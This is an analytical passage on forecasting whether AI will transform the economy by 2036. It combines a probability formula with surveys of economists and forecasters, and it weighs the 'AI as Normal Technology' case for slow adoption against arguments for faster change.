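AI could pass the work test without passing the growth test. Suppose intellectual work makes up 40% of an economy's production costs, and AI cuts the cost of that work by three-quarters over ten years. The same output then needs only 70% of the resources. If all the freed people and money move to other useful work and the mix of products stays the same, output rises by 43%, or about 3.6% a year. Adding normal growth brings the total to about 6% a year. Work that AI hasn't made cheaper, such as nursing and building, would by then account for 86% of all costs, so even free intellectual work would add little more. Growth of 10% would probably require AI to run robots or greatly speed up invention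 as well.

### One formula for both kinds of forecast

A ten-year forecast can combine the trend in current methods with the chance of a new paradigm:

P = d × [p + (1 − p) × q]

P is the chance of a transformation by the end of 2036. This requires AI that can do most paid intellectual work as well as a good professional, at a similar cost. The chance that current methods produce such AI in time is p. If they don't, q is the chance that someone finds a new paradigm and scales it up in time. Once such AI exists, d is the chance that it changes the economy enough to meet the chosen definition before the deadline.

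A reasonable value for q is 47%, the chance that Lindy's law gives of another transformer-sized discovery within eight years, which leaves two years to scale it up. For p, 30% might suit someone who finds the sceptics of LLMs fairly convincing, and 70% someone more impressed by the results of 2026. The chance of having the capability in time is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.47, or 63%, if p is 30%, and 84% if p is 70%. All these inputs are illustrative.

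| | Capability in time | P if d is 40% | P if d is 60% | P if d is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 30% | 63% | 25% | 38% | 50% |
| p = 70% | 84% | 34% | 50% | 67% |

Over these ranges, d matters most. Doubling d doubles the answer, while raising p from 30% to 70% increases it by only a third, because a new paradigm could still succeed if current methods fail. Two people who disagree sharply about LLMs can therefore give closer estimates than two who agree about LLMs but disagree about how fast companies change.

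If p is low, q matters about as much as d. With p at 30%, raising q from 20% to 80% raises the chance of having the capability in time from 44% to 86%.

The formula wrongly treats the three probabilities as independent. The most serious problem is timing. Companies have six years to adopt the result if current methods suffice by 2030, but only one year if it takes a new paradigm that matures in 2035. Suppose d is 60% in the first case and 20% in the second. P then falls from 38% to 25% if p is 30%, and from 50% to 45% if p is 70%. Raising p from 30% to 70% now nearly doubles P, so the dispute about LLMs matters much more than the table suggests.

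In Byrnes's scenario, by contrast, d could be higher for the new paradigm, because a superintelligence that appeared within two years might find ways round obstacles that slow down ordinary products.

q also depends on why current methods fail. If investors stopped paying for larger data centres, a new paradigm would be short of money too. If LLMs turned out to lack several separate abilities, one discovery might not be enough. Halving q to 24% lowers the 63% to 46%. On the other hand, LLMs that can't do most intellectual work could still help researchers find a new paradigm.

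### Why adoption might take decades

The best-known case for a low d is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to have very large effects, but at the pace of earlier technologies.

In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides that process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the LLM. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals then try the products on small jobs, and eventually organisations and habits adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, because products have to be reliable and safe, and the later stages depend on managers, laws and social norms. Faster AI research directly shortens only the first stage.

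Electricity is the usual precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same delay in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

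Poor reliability could be a long-lasting obstacle. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-written by Kapoor and Narayanan, which proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Two agents that each complete 90% of tasks correctly can save different amounts of labour. If one always fails on the same recognisable tenth, a manager can give those tasks to people and save 90% of the labour. If the other fails unpredictably, somebody has to check everything. If checking a task takes 30% as long as doing it, and people redo the failures, the saving falls to 60%.

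Cost is another obstacle, but it would delay a transformation only briefly, which would matter only if the capability arrived near the end of the ten years. Ord has argued that an hour of work from some AI agents now costs nearly as much as an hour of human work. If prices for a given level of ability keep falling as they have, an agent that costs 100 times as much as a person would match the person's cost in two or three years.

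Laws and physical processes may delay the transformation even after AI is capable of it. An AI might diagnose patients better than a doctor, but in a country where only doctors can sign prescriptions, patients would still need a doctor to get their medicine. It might also design a power station in a day, though builders would still need years to construct it.

### Replies to the case for slow adoption

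An AI that could do a whole remote job would require less reorganisation than electric motors did, because it could use the same email, documents and meetings as the person it replaced. If established companies hesitated, new ones could start with hardly any office staff and undercut them. The 2024 figures can also be read as evidence of fast adoption, since 40% of adults were using generative AI less than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

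In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens disputes how Narayanan and Kapoor measure adoption, and argues that AI wouldn't be a continuation of earlier technologies just because its effects were gradual at first. But oliviahelens also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The disagreement is about which question to ask, because oliviahelens cares more about whether AI will change what it means to be human.

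Better models alone won't settle the question. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled by readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was a disappointment. They maintain that their thesis would hold even if AI improved itself. Their thesis is therefore mainly about d, and the mathematical results of 2026, which raise p, do little to refute it. Evidence against it would have to come from ordinary companies and hospitals.

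Slow adoption is more plausible for the whole economy than for office work. Ten years is a short time to rebuild factories and rewrite medical law, but it is long enough for many companies to replace software.

### What the economy shows so far

The data to early 2026 show no transformation. US total factor productivity (TFP), the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by an average of about 1% a year over the five years to 2025. By comparison, information technology arguably added 0.65 percentage points to annual TFP growth during the computer boom of the late 1990s.

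The clearest effect AI may have had is on young workers. One of the studies that Karger and colleagues review found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it was unrelated to whether a worker's employer had adopted generative AI, so something else may have caused it. A third study found that the mix of occupations had hardly changed. A 2026 study found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, though wages there had not fallen.

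These figures are weak evidence about the next decade, because they mostly reflect people using models much less capable than those of late 2026. The same problem affects the lowest forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7% over ten years. He judged that most of the tasks AI could help with either had little value or could not yet be automated reliably. Other economists, starting from what GPT-4 could do, estimated between 0.5 and 1.3 points a year. After a decade, their upper figure would make the economy 14% larger than it would otherwise be, while growth of 10% a year instead of 2.4% would make it about twice as large.

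Theoretical models at the other end assume that AI automates both production and research. More output then pays for more AI, which produces more ideas and output, so growth keeps accelerating. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of such explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour, and they would presumably give lower odds for 2036.

### What economists expect from very capable AI

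Karger and colleagues tried to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who worked at AI companies or in AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

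Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in months or days. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average.

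| Median forecast of US growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters, if AI progress is rapid | 3.7% | 4.0% |

Even if machines beat people at most tasks, the typical economist expects growth like that of the 1950s and 1960s. The economists also don't expect office jobs to disappear. In their rapid scenario, white-collar workers make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, almost the same share as in 2025. But the share of adults in the labour force falls to 55%, and AI accounts for roughly ten million of the lost jobs.

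They most often attributed modest growth to slow adoption. That explains a low figure for 2029 much better than one for the late 2040s, when companies would have had at least 15 years to adopt the technology. Other problems, such as an ageing population and energy shortages, could last longer, but it is hard to see why they would offset most of the gains from research that runs many times faster.

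Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in economists' forecasts of growth in 2030. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1% of the total, and disagreement about how capable AI would be accounted for only 0.3%. Most of the rest was each forecaster's own uncertainty. This seems to confirm that d is the most important unknown.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, though. The calculation merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counted disagreement over which of the two was more likely as disagreement about economics. The economists also thought that even rapid progress would add less than one percentage point to growth in 2025–2029. If they are wrong, beliefs about AI's capabilities matter far more.

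### What the panels say about dates

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined by two conditions. A commercial AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results, which look very different from some older surveys:

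| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 33 superforecasters, 2022 | AGI, as Metaculus defines it | 25% chance by 2048 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | AI outperforms people at all tasks | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI automates all human jobs | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% chance by 2100; if so, median year 2050 |
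| Panel superforecasters, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 80% chance by 2100; if so, median year 2047 |

The figure of 2116 comes from a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*. As in the 2017 survey, researchers put the automation of all jobs decades later than AI outperforming people at all tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that Metaculus's definition is both too strict and too loose. The definition requires robotics, which many kinds of remote work don't, but it doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific insights.

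If AGI arrives by 2100, the panel's experts give a 25% chance that it will come by 2039. Multiplying this by the 80% chance that it arrives by 2100 gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, and less by the end of 2036. The illustrative inputs gave between 63% and 84% for a similar capability. To get below 20%, p and q would each have to be around 10%.

Part of the difference comes from the demanding definition of AGI, which AI wouldn't meet if it lagged in even one occupation. But the experts may also underestimate the pace of progress. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. Before the survey closed, METR found that Anthropic's Mythos could complete tasks of about three hours at that success rate. If this length doubles every seven months, the slower of METR's two rates, it will reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts' date would be right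 only if progress slowed sharply soon. However, METR's tasks are easier to check than most office work, so even if the experts are wrong about them, they may not be equally wrong about AGI.

The panel's experts also gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and another 35% that it would match agriculture or the rise of humans. The comparison with electricity is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The 35% chance of a larger impact is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, unless AI can matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

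The experts are more cautious about growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports answers from June and July 2026. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow 5% in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10% growth. Using that one-in-ten chance for d would reduce P to between 6% and 8%, even with the generous inputs for capability. The value of d for 2036 could be lower still, since the experts were forecasting growth in 2050.

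The wording of such questions can mislead readers as well as respondents. In the panel's first results, published in 2025, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The original wording could be read as saying that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But an expert who was certain that a borderline outcome would split the panel could give the same 23% as one who saw a 23% chance of a unanimous vote. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

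Individual forecasters also revise their forecasts in response to news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracked people who had published several forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Only one of them moved to an earlier date in 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If forecasts can shift together that quickly, a survey from last year is a poor guide to what the same people believe now.

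### A case for near-zero odds

In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI by that year well below 0.1%, comparing it to the chance of the Green Party's Jill Stein winning the US presidency. The post appeared in October 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, many of whom take early dates seriously. Bouchard counts a system as AGI only if it learns from as few examples as a person does and matches people in reliability, originality and handling new problems.

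One reader objected that AI could automate all human labour while learning less efficiently than humans do. Bouchard replied that novelty occurs all the time, so an AI that couldn't cope with it couldn't replace scientists or journalists. The reply is reasonable for those jobs, but much paid work is repetitive enough that a company could train an AI once on a million examples and use it everywhere.

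Bouchard argued that benchmarks favour tasks that LLMs can do and software can mark, that agents mostly failed in practice, and that businesses had gained little from AI. Some of the evidence soon went out of date. Bouchard's post said that LLMs had never made a novel scientific discovery, and Bouchard argued in the comments that a judge could easily tell them from people, citing their scores of under 30% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. LLMs have since settled famous conjectures, and Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on those puzzles. The point about small economic effects has held up better, at least in the data to early 2026.

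The post also cited a survey in which about three-quarters of AI experts thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. A reply to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, which uses the same survey, notes that "unlikely" is compatible with a 10% chance. A 10% chance would be a hundred times Bouchard's upper limit.

The longest exchange was about new paradigms. Bouchard thought it extremely unlikely that a new paradigm could go from conception to AGI in seven years. A commenter who also doubted that LLMs would become AGI pointed out that LLMs went from being the subject of a paper or two in 2018 to solving olympiad problems seven years later. The commenter suggested starting from about even odds. Bouchard answered that LLMs still weren't AGI after those seven years, and that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, took 41 years to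 get from an early form to success in image recognition. The commenter replied that the right idea might already be in an obscure ten-year-old paper, in which case much of the wait could be over.

The formula gives a chance of AGI below 0.1% only if p and q are both below 0.1%. Bouchard put the chance that low for LLMs, but he gave no figure for a new paradigm and called the chance that somebody had already conceived the right one "basically unknowable". If he can't estimate that chance, he has no basis for being 99.9% sure that a new paradigm won't arrive in time.
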